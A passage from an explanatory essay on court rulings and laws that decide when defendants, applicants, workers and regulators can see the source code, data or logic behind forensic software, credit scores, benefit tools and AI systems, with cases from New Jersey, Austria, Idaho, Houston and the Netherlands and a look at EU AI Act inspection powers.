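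Perlin testified for two days at a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code, the outside software it relied on, and the engineering records. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection on its own terms, which included a $1 million penalty for mishandling the material. The trial judge refused the request, but the New Jersey Appellate Division overturned that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

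The judges drew on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which said that independent scientists should ask two questions about such programs: whether the method is valid, and whether the software carries it out correctly. Nobody independent had answered the second question for TrueAllele. The defence's expert, a systems engineer named Nathaniel Adams who had examined the code of two similar programs, explained why it mattered. Under the ruling, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for a program's code, and a judge should consider four factors:

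1. whether there is a rational basis for the order, including how far expert testimony supports it;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
4. anything else particular to the case.

Pickett met this test and was entitled to the code and the records of testing, bugs and changes, all under a protective order. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the court wrote. It reasoned that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's secrets, and was never meant to hide relevant information from defendants. According to Criminal Legal News, the judges called other courts' reliance on an earlier decision, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a "house of cards", because those courts had repeated without examination its view that scientists could validate TrueAllele without the code.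 It also reports that the judges wanted the protective order to have "teeth", such as criminal contempt and the suspension of a lawyer's licence.

*Chubbs* and *Pickett* both require a defendant to show need, so their formal tests differ less than their results. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court accepted, as proof of need, an expert's explanation of how such programs fail. In *Chubbs*, the California court asked why this defendant needed this code in addition to what he already had.

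Two years later, New Jersey judges applied *Pickett* to facial recognition. Police had used it to identify Francisco Arteaga as the main suspect in the 2019 robbery of a phone shop. He denied the crime and said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). The defence requested thirteen items, supported by an expert's declaration, and the trial judge refused. The appeals court reversed that decision (Mawla, 2023). Arteaga reportedly then accepted a plea deal after years in jail, so the match was never tested at trial.

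### The New Jersey rule in 2026

Other defendants copied Arteaga's list, including Tybear Miles, whom New Jersey charged with a murder in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in video from nearby as someone he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave the police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the man's profile picture through a regional facial recognition system, which returned a police photograph of Miles. The informant then said the photograph showed Fat Daddy.

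The trial judge ordered the state to hand over all thirteen items. The defence received four pages of search results. Miles came eighth out of ten candidates in one search, and pictures of Miles took the top five places in the other. Prosecutors had asked the State Police for records, but the agency found no record of any search in the case.

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (24 June 2026), Douglas Fasciale wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court that judges should not treat the list as a checklist. He had also written the *Pickett* opinion, as an appeals judge. The table shows what became of the thirteen items.

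| What Miles asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | State must produce |
| Operator's report, notes and qualifications | State must produce |
| Original photograph searched, and any edited copies | State must produce |
| Results in government accuracy tests, and an explanation of the scores | State must produce |
| Matching photograph and full list of candidates | State had produced part |
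| Error rates | State must produce key measures, including public documents |
| Details of the database | State must produce basic information |
| Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Only on proof of need, if proprietary |
| Source code | Only on proof of need |

The state had argued that facial recognition had only provided a lead, which it would not mention at trial. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, also told the court that the technology had played a minimal role. Fasciale replied that the results could still help Miles by casting doubt on the people who identified him, showing flaws in the investigation, or pointing to another suspect, since one search had ranked seven candidates above him. According to the opinion, this basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition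 Use* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, stressed the same passage.

Miles may ask for the code again if he can show that he needs it. His own lawyer had told the judges, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." That was a sensible concession, because the code of a learned model reveals little about its errors. The search records matter more. Michael King, an expert in biometrics, told the court that police may set the bar for a match low so that a search returns a full list. A search can therefore produce ten plausible names even when the right person isn't in the database. The operator's settings would show that the bar was low, but the code probably would not.

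### What happened when somebody looked

New Jersey's confidence in code review goes back to *State v. Chun* (2008), a challenge to the Alcotest 7110 breathalyser. The state Supreme Court had the device's maker, Draeger, disclose the code, and each side had a software firm review it. The reviewers found that the program set aside memory for only two breath samples, so a third, when one was required, could corrupt the result. The court ordered a correction and a way of recalculating the affected results, but held that the machine was otherwise reliable. Inspection therefore also helped prosecutors, who could keep using a device that had passed a serious review.

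New York City's DNA program fared worse under code review. The city's medical examiner wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret small or mixed samples. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, a gun possession case, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence the code under a protective order. Adams, who later advised Pickett, found that the program sometimes left out data from parts of the DNA. The laboratory had not disclosed this step in its published descriptions, and its effect on the result was hard to predict. Prosecutors dropped the DNA evidence before Caproni ruled on it. In October 2017 she lifted the protective order at the request of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, which then published the code.

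The review established that FST differed from its public description, a discrepancy that the tests behind its approval had not revealed. The New Jersey Appellate Division overstated this when it said that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that the city had to eliminate it. The laboratory called the adjustment minor and had already stopped using FST for new cases in January 2017, explaining that new FBI requirements made a different program necessary. The court also referred to thousands of prosecutions, whereas the laboratory's figure was about 1,350 cases.

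A third example in *Pickett* is also disputed. The judges wrote that analysts found misleading errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, after its makers were forced to reveal the code in 2015. Less than two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) objected that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. The company had acknowledged coding faults in 2015, which Queensland's authorities said had affected results in 60 criminal cases. But laboratories seem to have found these faults through ordinary use of the program. If so, the faults are evidence that code contains mistakes, and that people who can run it find some of them, more than evidence for code review.

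These reviews found a narrow bug and an undisclosed step, but neither proved that an innocent person had gone to prison. There have been few such reviews, and lawyers probably seek them when they already suspect a problem, so the results can't show how common errors are.

A company's refusal to disclose its code can help a defendant challenge its tool. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold American police a service called Cybercheck, which it said could use public data and machine learning to place a suspect's phone near a crime scene. According to press reports in 2024, defence lawyers in several states asked how it worked, the company would not hand over the code, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence. In one Ohio murder case, the judge reportedly excluded it. Unlike DNA programs, Cybercheck had no substantial body of independent tests supporting it. The courts did not need to find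 an error, because nobody could show that the results were reliable.

### What tests can catch

The accuracy tests that vendors offer in place of code can reveal more than their critics sometimes allow. DNA programs report a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of a sample. Suppose the DNA pattern on a gun has a probability of 0.02 if the defendant contributed to it and 0.00002 if a stranger did instead. Then

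likelihood ratio = 0.02 ÷ 0.00002 = 1,000

A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA pattern is a thousand times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if he did not. A laboratory can't look up the true ratio, but it can check whether the program's ratios are too high without reading its code. If the model is correct, the ratios for people who did not contribute average 1. At most one in 1,000 of them can therefore score 1,000 or more, because two such scores would raise the average to at least 2. If a laboratory compares a sample with 100,000 people who did not contribute, it should expect no more than about 100 to reach 1,000. If 400 do, the program is overstating the evidence.

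This check gets weaker as the ratio gets larger. To check a ratio of a trillion, the laboratory would need more than a trillion comparisons. Simple error counts have a similar limit. If a program makes no false matches in 300 trials, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a program with a 1% error rate would get through 300 trials without a mistake only about 5% of the time. But those trials can't show whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

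Tests can also miss rare conditions. Suppose one driver in 100 has to give a third breath sample. A study of 200 ordinary tests would include about two such drivers on average, with a 13% chance of including none. An engineer who reads the code can see that the program has room for only two samples, however rarely it needs a third. But reading the code won't reveal that the breath sensor gives high results in cold weather, which a test in a cold room would.

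| Possible fault | Accuracy tests | Records of this case | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors on ordinary samples | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Error in a rare condition | Only if the tests include it | Can show that the condition arose | Often |
| Undisclosed step that drops data | Seldom | Seldom | Yes |
| Match figure of a trillion that should be a billion | No | No | Sometimes |
| Higher error rate for some groups | Yes, if reported by group | No | Rarely, in a learned model |
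| Operator edited the photograph or ignored a better match | No | Yes | No |

A defence expert can test some of a program's behaviour without its code if the vendor supplies a working copy. The expert could run the case sample with different settings, for example by assuming four contributors and then three, and see whether the likelihood ratio falls from a million to ten. This would have been a useful compromise in *Chubbs*.

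### Whether vendors need a privilege

*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that vendors don't need a special privilege to protect their code when a defendant has no need for it, because the ordinary rules already do this. A defendant has to show that the material is relevant, and a judge can cancel an oppressive demand and limit who sees the rest with a protective order. A privilege matters only when a request has survived those checks. It then keeps relevant evidence from a defendant because of a risk of leaks that the protective order already addresses. Courts routinely use such orders when competitors sue each other, and a criminal defendant is much less likely than a competitor to use the code in a rival product.

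Vendors can fairly object that each case lets more experts see the code, and that some of those experts work on competing products or advise many defendants. A judge can refuse a particular expert for that reason. The time needed for review is a better objection. In *Pickett*, Perlin estimated that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. But a reviewer looks for particular faults and does not have to understand every line, and an AI assistant can now search a program of that size quickly. The protective order would have to allow an assistant that runs on a computer without internet access, because sending the code to an outside service could breach the order.

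Dropping the privilege would change the result in fewer cases than the dispute suggests. Miles would probably have lost his first request for code under Wexler's approach too, since his lawyer could not say the code was relevant. Chubbs might well have won. The trial judge had already found reason to order disclosure, and Chubbs lost only because the privilege also required him to show need.

If a vendor still refuses to disclose its code, *The Missing Algorithm* proposes that the judge let jurors draw a limited inference against the prosecution, as courts sometimes do when a party fails to call an important witness. The vendor would not have to disclose anything, but jurors impressed by a ratio of a trillion may ignore the inference. Excluding the evidence, as the trial judge in *Chubbs* did, gives prosecutors a stronger reason to buy software from companies that will disclose their code.

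### A rule on hold and a bill that lapsed

The federal courts have been considering a rule on AI evidence for three years. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must show that the methods behind an opinion, including any AI tool, are reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for instance when an officer who only ran a facial recognition program reports its result. In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's standards to such "machine-generated" evidence.

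Comments were mixed, and most objected that "machine-generated" was too broad. In May, Furman (2026) explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee had redrafted the rule but would not put it forward yet. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances it would accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

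The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, for example through research licences, and whether the opponent knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude those results, although an expert could overcome this with studies showing a low error rate. Vendors would therefore keep much of their argument about testing, but would find it harder to use if they refused to let outsiders run the tests.

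The rule would not have changed any of the main cases above. Perlin testified as an expert about TrueAllele, so *Frye* or Rule 702 already governed his evidence, and prosecutors in *Miles* did not plan to present the facial recognition results. The rule also doesn't govern discovery, so it wouldn't entitle a defendant to any code.

The draft's prospects look poor. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee overseeing Furman's also took no action in June and sent the rule back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, lists questions in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* for a symposium the committee had scheduled for October on whether the rule is needed. An undated Law360 report,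 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, a solution that Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Under Bellin's proposal, an officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit. The existing exceptions to the rule would determine which AI statements a jury could hear. This would keep out some untested results, but it wouldn't give defendants access to the tools behind the results that were admitted.

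Congress has considered abolishing the privilege in federal criminal cases. The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* would have allowed "no trade secret evidentiary privilege" for relevant evidence while leaving the ordinary rules of procedure in place, much as Wexler recommends. It would also have required testing standards for forensic programs. The office of Rep. Mark Takano, one of its sponsors, argued (2024) that judges consistently side with developers, which was no longer accurate after *Johnson*, *Pickett* and *Arteaga*. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers try again for US bill that opens forensic black boxes* called it the third attempt. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it by late 2026.

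Even if the bill had passed, it would have applied only in federal courts, and almost all the cases described here were in state courts. The exception was *Johnson*, in which Caproni ordered disclosure without the bill. States can pass their own rules, as Idaho did in 2019 when it required the makers of risk scores used before trial to open them to public inspection and barred them from claiming trade secrecy against a defendant's request. That rule would help a defendant in Loomis's position only if a legislature extended it to the scores that judges see at sentencing.

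## Is an explanation enough for people refused benefits, work or credit?

Most people who lose out because of a program never stand trial, so they have no defence lawyer to ask for its code. They are refused something and want to know why. In the European Union they often have a legal right to an explanation, which a court defined in a dispute over a phone contract.

### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain its logic. The firm claimed that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score showing very good credit standing,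 which did not explain the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled against the firm in October 2019. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the firm had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing since the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the firm ought to provide. The expert listed the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert said, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

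The Vienna judges then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how much of this the law required. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A company can't meet the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible, and it does not have to disclose the full algorithm. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

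If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court of Justice held that a state cannot fix the outcome in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. In 2014, under pre-GDPR rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA's interest in keeping its formula and weights secret outweighed people's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025).

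The Vienna judges also worried that the firm could tell CK something false if she can't verify the explanation, and the ruling only partly answers this. The Court of Justice replied that CK may see her own data and check that it is correct, and that the firm would have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal. But CK noticed the difference only because the two results contradicted each other. If the firm had sent her a plausible but false explanation, she would have had no reason to doubt it, and no court or authority would have looked at the real calculation.

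### Who can ask

Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade association. The authority warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Companies that claim a trade secret would have to show the authority the material, and those that refuse to explain or cooperate could face fines.

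Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since been stricter about who qualifies. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about SCHUFA that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it. In 2021 a man asked an Austrian credit agency to explain how it had scored him. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and a bad score could lead it to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. The lower court ruled that this entitled him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment on 11 June 2026 because the mere possibility of an automated decision does not create a right to an explanation, and the lower court had not established that any particular decision had affected him.

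This follows the wording of the law, which grants the right only where there is an automated decision, and it spares agencies from explaining scores that nobody used. But a shopper who is offered only payment in advance may not know that a score was the reason. Blasek describes how a refused borrower can end up without an explanation. The bank does not explain the score because it says it made no automated decision of its own, and the credit agency sends general information from its privacy policy. The recent rulings stop the agency from responding this way, provided the borrower can identify the decision. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report a further request for a Court of Justice ruling on scoring.

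### One applicant and four faults

Suppose a lender gives loans to anyone who scores 55 or more under this rule:

score = 20 + income points + job points − 15 × missed payments

Applicants get one point for every €100 of monthly income, up to 40, and three points for each year in their current job, up to 15. Only payments missed in the last two years count. One applicant earns €2,800 a month, has been in her job for four years, and missed a payment three years ago. She should score 20 + 28 + 12 = 60 and get the loan, but the lender refuses her.

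The lender may have recorded her income as €1,800, which would give her 50 points. If it tells her that an income of €2,300 would have been enough, she will see the mistake at once, because she earns more than that.

Or the lender may have counted the old missed payment, which would give her 45. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan without that missed payment. Since she did miss one, the refusal sounds fair. She can object only if the lender also tells her that missed payments stop counting after two years.

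The third possibility is a coding fault. A programmer has typed 20 instead of 40 as the maximum for income, so the applicant gets 20 + 20 + 12 = 52. The lender tells her that one more year in her job would have been enough, which is true, because it would bring her to 55. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of explanation might be sufficient, but it hides the fault. The Vienna expert's longer list would include her 20 points for income, but if the lender drew up the list from the faulty program, the maximum of 20 would look like company policy. Somebody has to compare the program with the rule that the lender meant to apply to discover the mistake. Spain's Supreme Court gave much the same reason for releasing the code of BOSCO, the electricity discount program.

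Now suppose the lender makes none of these mistakes, but the applicant took a new job last year after parental leave. She scores 20 + 28 + 3 = 51, and the lender correctly tells her that two more years in the job would have been enough. She can't tell from this explanation whether the rule treats women worse than men. Say the lender refuses 250 of every 1,000 men and 400 of every 1,000 women. If she asked 20 women who had applied, she would expect to find eight refusals, but a group of 20 has about a one in ten chance of eight or more refusals even at the men's rate. The lender's figures for 1,000 women would leave no doubt about the gap, but whether it was justified depends partly on how well people with short job histories repay.

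| Fault | What would have changed the result | Points for each factor, with the rules | Results for many applicants | The program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong income on file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Old missed payment counted | Only if the time limit is given | Yes | Seldom | If the code caused it |
| Income capped at 20 points | No | Only if the rules don't come from the faulty program | Sometimes | Yes |
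| Women refused more often | No | Seldom | Yes | Seldom, in a learned model |

A learned model's decision is harder to explain because the model has no simple list of points. The lender can still search for a change that would have reversed the decision, but there may be hundreds, and the lender chooses which to mention. It could tell an applicant that earning €300 more would have been enough, without mentioning that a different postcode would have been enough too.

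### Teachers who could not check their scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the Texas average and divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A teacher whose pupils fall 3 points short gets −1.99 and a rating of "below" if the standard error is 1.51, but −2.01 and a rating of "well below" if it is 1.49. The district counted teachers at −2 or less as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. It kept far more than that, but a quarter of the teachers it called ineffective left in 2013–14.

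Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. As a partial explanation, the district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the pupils linked to them, with the share of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. A teacher could have used the list to spot a pupil she had never taught. But the district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores and that it did not check the scores either.

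The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that because the program compares teachers with one another, a mistake in one teacher's record can change everyone else's score. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct mistakes, partly because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change all the other scores. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which an employer had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the samples had been destroyed. The constitutional right to due process requires the state to give people a fair chance to answer before it takes away something they are entitled to. A description of how the laboratory worked did not satisfy that right, because the controllers, like the teachers, needed a chance to test the evidence themselves.

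Smith did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that when a public body makes such decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to serve any rational purpose, which failed because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. On this view a school district may judge its staff by a crude measure as long as someone outside the vendor can check it.

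The ruling let the due process claim go to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The district, which had stopped using EVAAS the year before, agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

Access to the code alone would not have solved the problem either. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. Each calculation depends on test results from pupils all over the state, and schools can't give those to every teacher who gets a low rating. An independent auditor could rerun the scores under a duty of confidentiality, but the district had not hired one.

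### The spreadsheet in Idaho

In Idaho, the state itself owned the system it kept secret. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received support at home through Medicaid, and the state set a yearly spending limit for each of them. Around 2011, many of these budgets fell sharply. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023) describes a man whose budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000 with no reason given. Eppink, a lawyer who represents the claimants, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the new figures and was told that the system was a trade secret. The claimants sued in 2012, and within weeks a federal court ordered disclosure. The system was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

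The formulas were easy to follow. For one woman, the spreadsheet started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before making other adjustments. A letter setting out these sums would have explained the calculation well, but it would not have shown her whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to subtract.

To find that out, the claimants had to look at how the state had derived the amounts. The state had started with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or impossible figures such as a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) puts the share of unused records at 66%, but its own figures give about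 79%. The data also included far fewer records from one region than it should have. The state itself estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to between 10% and 15% of people, and it had never checked how many actually received one.

Judge Lynn Winmill also noted that when the state still reviewed budgets by hand on request, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they checked. This share doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong overall, because people with good budgets had little reason to ask for a review, but it does show that most complaints were justified. Winmill ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process.

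His remedies show that he didn't think an explanation was enough by itself. The state had to give reasons for each cut, in enough detail for the person to contest it. It had to let claimants see the parts of a scoring booklet that assessors used to work out how much help each claimant needed, and let them use those parts at a hearing. It also had to improve the tool, test it regularly, and make sure every claimant had a competent person to help with an appeal. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and a coordinator who worked with them testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice.

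The state had kept the booklet out of hearings to satisfy its publisher, which feared losing sales and feared that people would game the assessment if they knew the assessors' prompts. Winmill thought that a protective order, like those judges use in criminal trials, and access limited to the scoring pages could largely address both concerns. Without the booklet, a claimant could not show that an assessor had copied a number wrongly or overestimated what the claimant could do unaided. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

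The same dispute arose over the next assessment tool. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the state argued in 2023 that claimants didn't need the tool's manual because the budget notice would tell them everything due process required. The claimants' lawyers were not asking for unlimited distribution. The court ruled that cutting budgets with a tool while hiding its manual "defies logic", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). By then, Eppink says, the publisher had withdrawn its tool rather than risk letting Medicaid recipients see a manual that it sold on its website for $130. In September 2025 the state was still choosing a replacement.

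Disclosure exposed the faults only after a good deal of work. According to Eppink, the claimants spent more than $40,000 on three experts and used over 2,000 hours of legal staff time, and no official who testified could explain why particular budgets had fallen. Few people with a disputed budget can pay for that. The partial settlement that opened the formulas to the public probably helps them most by letting everyone use one expert's work.

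### A model the Dutch state would not show

The Dutch government told people even less about SyRI, a system it used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked records that different public bodies held about people in selected areas and flagged those who seemed worth investigating. The government did not routinely tell people that their records had been processed. It also kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour.

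Campaigners challenged the legislation itself, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court found that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but the state had to show that an intrusion on this scale was proportionate, and its secrecy prevented it from doing so. The state said that SyRI used fairly simple methods, but the court could not check this without the model. The judges also saw a danger that the system would "inadvertently make connections based on bias" (quoted in EPIC's *Dutch Court Rules Secret Welfare Algorithm Violates Human Rights*, 2020), and nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had dealt with it.

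The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it did not order the state to publish the model. As in Houston, the public body could keep the model secret but could no longer use the system. The campaigners did much better than British claimants have under freedom of information law, because the court had to decide whether the state had justified its use of the system. Any gap in the evidence therefore counted against the state. A tribunal hearing a request for documents instead decides whether releasing them would do harm.

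An individual explanation would not have fixed this. A family that learned it had been flagged because of low water use and a housing benefit claim could show that it had been away for the summer, but not that the state had run the system mainly in poor districts or that the indicators picked out migrants. Somebody has to see the model or its results across the population to show that.

### Drivers and call-centre staff

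Disputes at work are often about whether a machine made the decision. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges thought this review was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation of an automated decision. Ola had to explain its use of automated profiles, including a score for the likelihood of fraud. Both companies argued that they were protecting trade secrets and their defences against cheats. The court did not make them hand over their algorithms, but it held that drivers needed to know the main factors and how much each one counted. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in CK's case two years later.

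Under the Amsterdam approach, an employee's signature is not enough to make a decision human. Otherwise, any company could avoid the duty by hiring somebody to approve whatever the software proposed.

The drivers also planned to pool the data that each had obtained from the companies, working with the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. The courts rejected the argument that this was an abuse of the right of access. Five hundred drivers' records might show, for example, that the app offers less work to people who turn down cheap trips, which no single driver could establish. Drivers with a grievance are more likely to join, so the sample may show worse treatment than the workforce as a whole receives. The companies could correct that by publishing the full figures.

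Since 2021, Spain's labour code has given works councils the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms and AI systems that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. A July 2025 judgment about Foundever, which runs customer service centres, concerned this right. Unlike the right under the GDPR, it applies even if no one suspects that a machine made a decision about them, and it also covers systems that only influence a manager. Employers worried about rivals can share sensitive details in confidence, because Spanish law binds works council members to secrecy.

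The Spanish provision is better suited to finding a bad rule than a bad result. If a call centre ranks workers by average call length, a staff representative who learns this can object that the ranking penalises whoever gets the hardest customers. But the provision does not mention error rates or results for different groups, so she may have to ask separately how many disabled colleagues were ranked at the bottom.

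Borrowers and benefit claimants have no works council. Their closest substitute is the data protection authority. Under the GDPR, the authority can require a lender to provide all the information the authority needs for its work, including the results for every applicant.

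## Does inspection in confidence work in practice?

A data protection authority that collects a lender's results must keep them confidential, so applicants learn only what the authority chooses to tell them. Other bodies now inspect AI systems on similar terms. Some can legally demand access, while others see whatever a company agrees to show them.

| Inspector | What it can get | What it can publish | If the company refuses |
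|---|---|---|---|
| National authority under the EU's AI Act | Documents and data, and source code as a last resort | Findings, without trade secrets | Fines, or an order to withdraw the system |
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents, then access to the model itself | Findings, without trade secrets | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
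| Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act | A large platform's internal data | Results, which they must publish free of charge | Fine on the platform of up to 6% of turnover |
| British and American government institutes | What the company agrees to | What the agreement allows | Nothing |
| Private reviewers such as METR | What the company agrees to | What the company clears | Nothing |

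### Inspectors under the AI Act

Suppose the benefits agency is in the EU, and a disability charity believes the agency's model flags disabled claimants too often. The charity would complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks whether products meet EU rules. The AI Act gives these authorities powers over "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many uses of AI in benefits, hiring and credit. According to the law firm CMS, an authority can demand the data used to train, validate and test a system, among other things.

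Under *Article 74* of the Act, the authority could see the source code only after making a reasoned request and meeting two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and the authority must have exhausted tests and audits based on the vendor's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This is consistent with the vendors' argument that tests can often replace code, but the vendor doesn't decide when tests are insufficient. In the charity's case, the authority would probably never need the code, because results for disabled and other claimants would show the gap.

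The language model that writes the agency's case summaries is harder to inspect, because the vendor may have bought it from another company and know little about it. If the authority can't get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

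Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and information from the model's developer. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model directly. The Commission can ask for access through an API (an interface for sending the model questions from a program) or by other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

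Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. An authority can still announce that a system breaks the law, because the EU's general rules on market surveillance tell authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting users. The charity could therefore learn that the model was unlawful without learning how it worked. An equality body could go further, because Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights ask the authority to organise technical tests and take a close part in them. The same duty of confidentiality applies to what they learn.

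Nobody can yet judge most of these powers by results. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems such as the benefits model, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until those dates an authority has no high-risk requirements to check, so it can hardly show that it needs the source code to check them.

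### What happened when researchers asked X

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a longer record. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes for researchers to study the systemic risks of the largest platforms. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform for data already visible on its site. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that is not visible there.

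The second route more closely resembles inspecting an AI system. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that access would expose a security weakness or a trade secret, but it has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides. This procedure lets a company protect a genuine secret, but claiming to have one isn't enough to block a request.

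The evidence so far comes from the first route and from Elon Musk's platform X. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. X sometimes asked applicants for more detail on one point and then rejected them on another, and it steered rejected applicants towards a paid service. Its standard research access was equivalent to a service anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more, so X could hardly have refused it as a trade secret.

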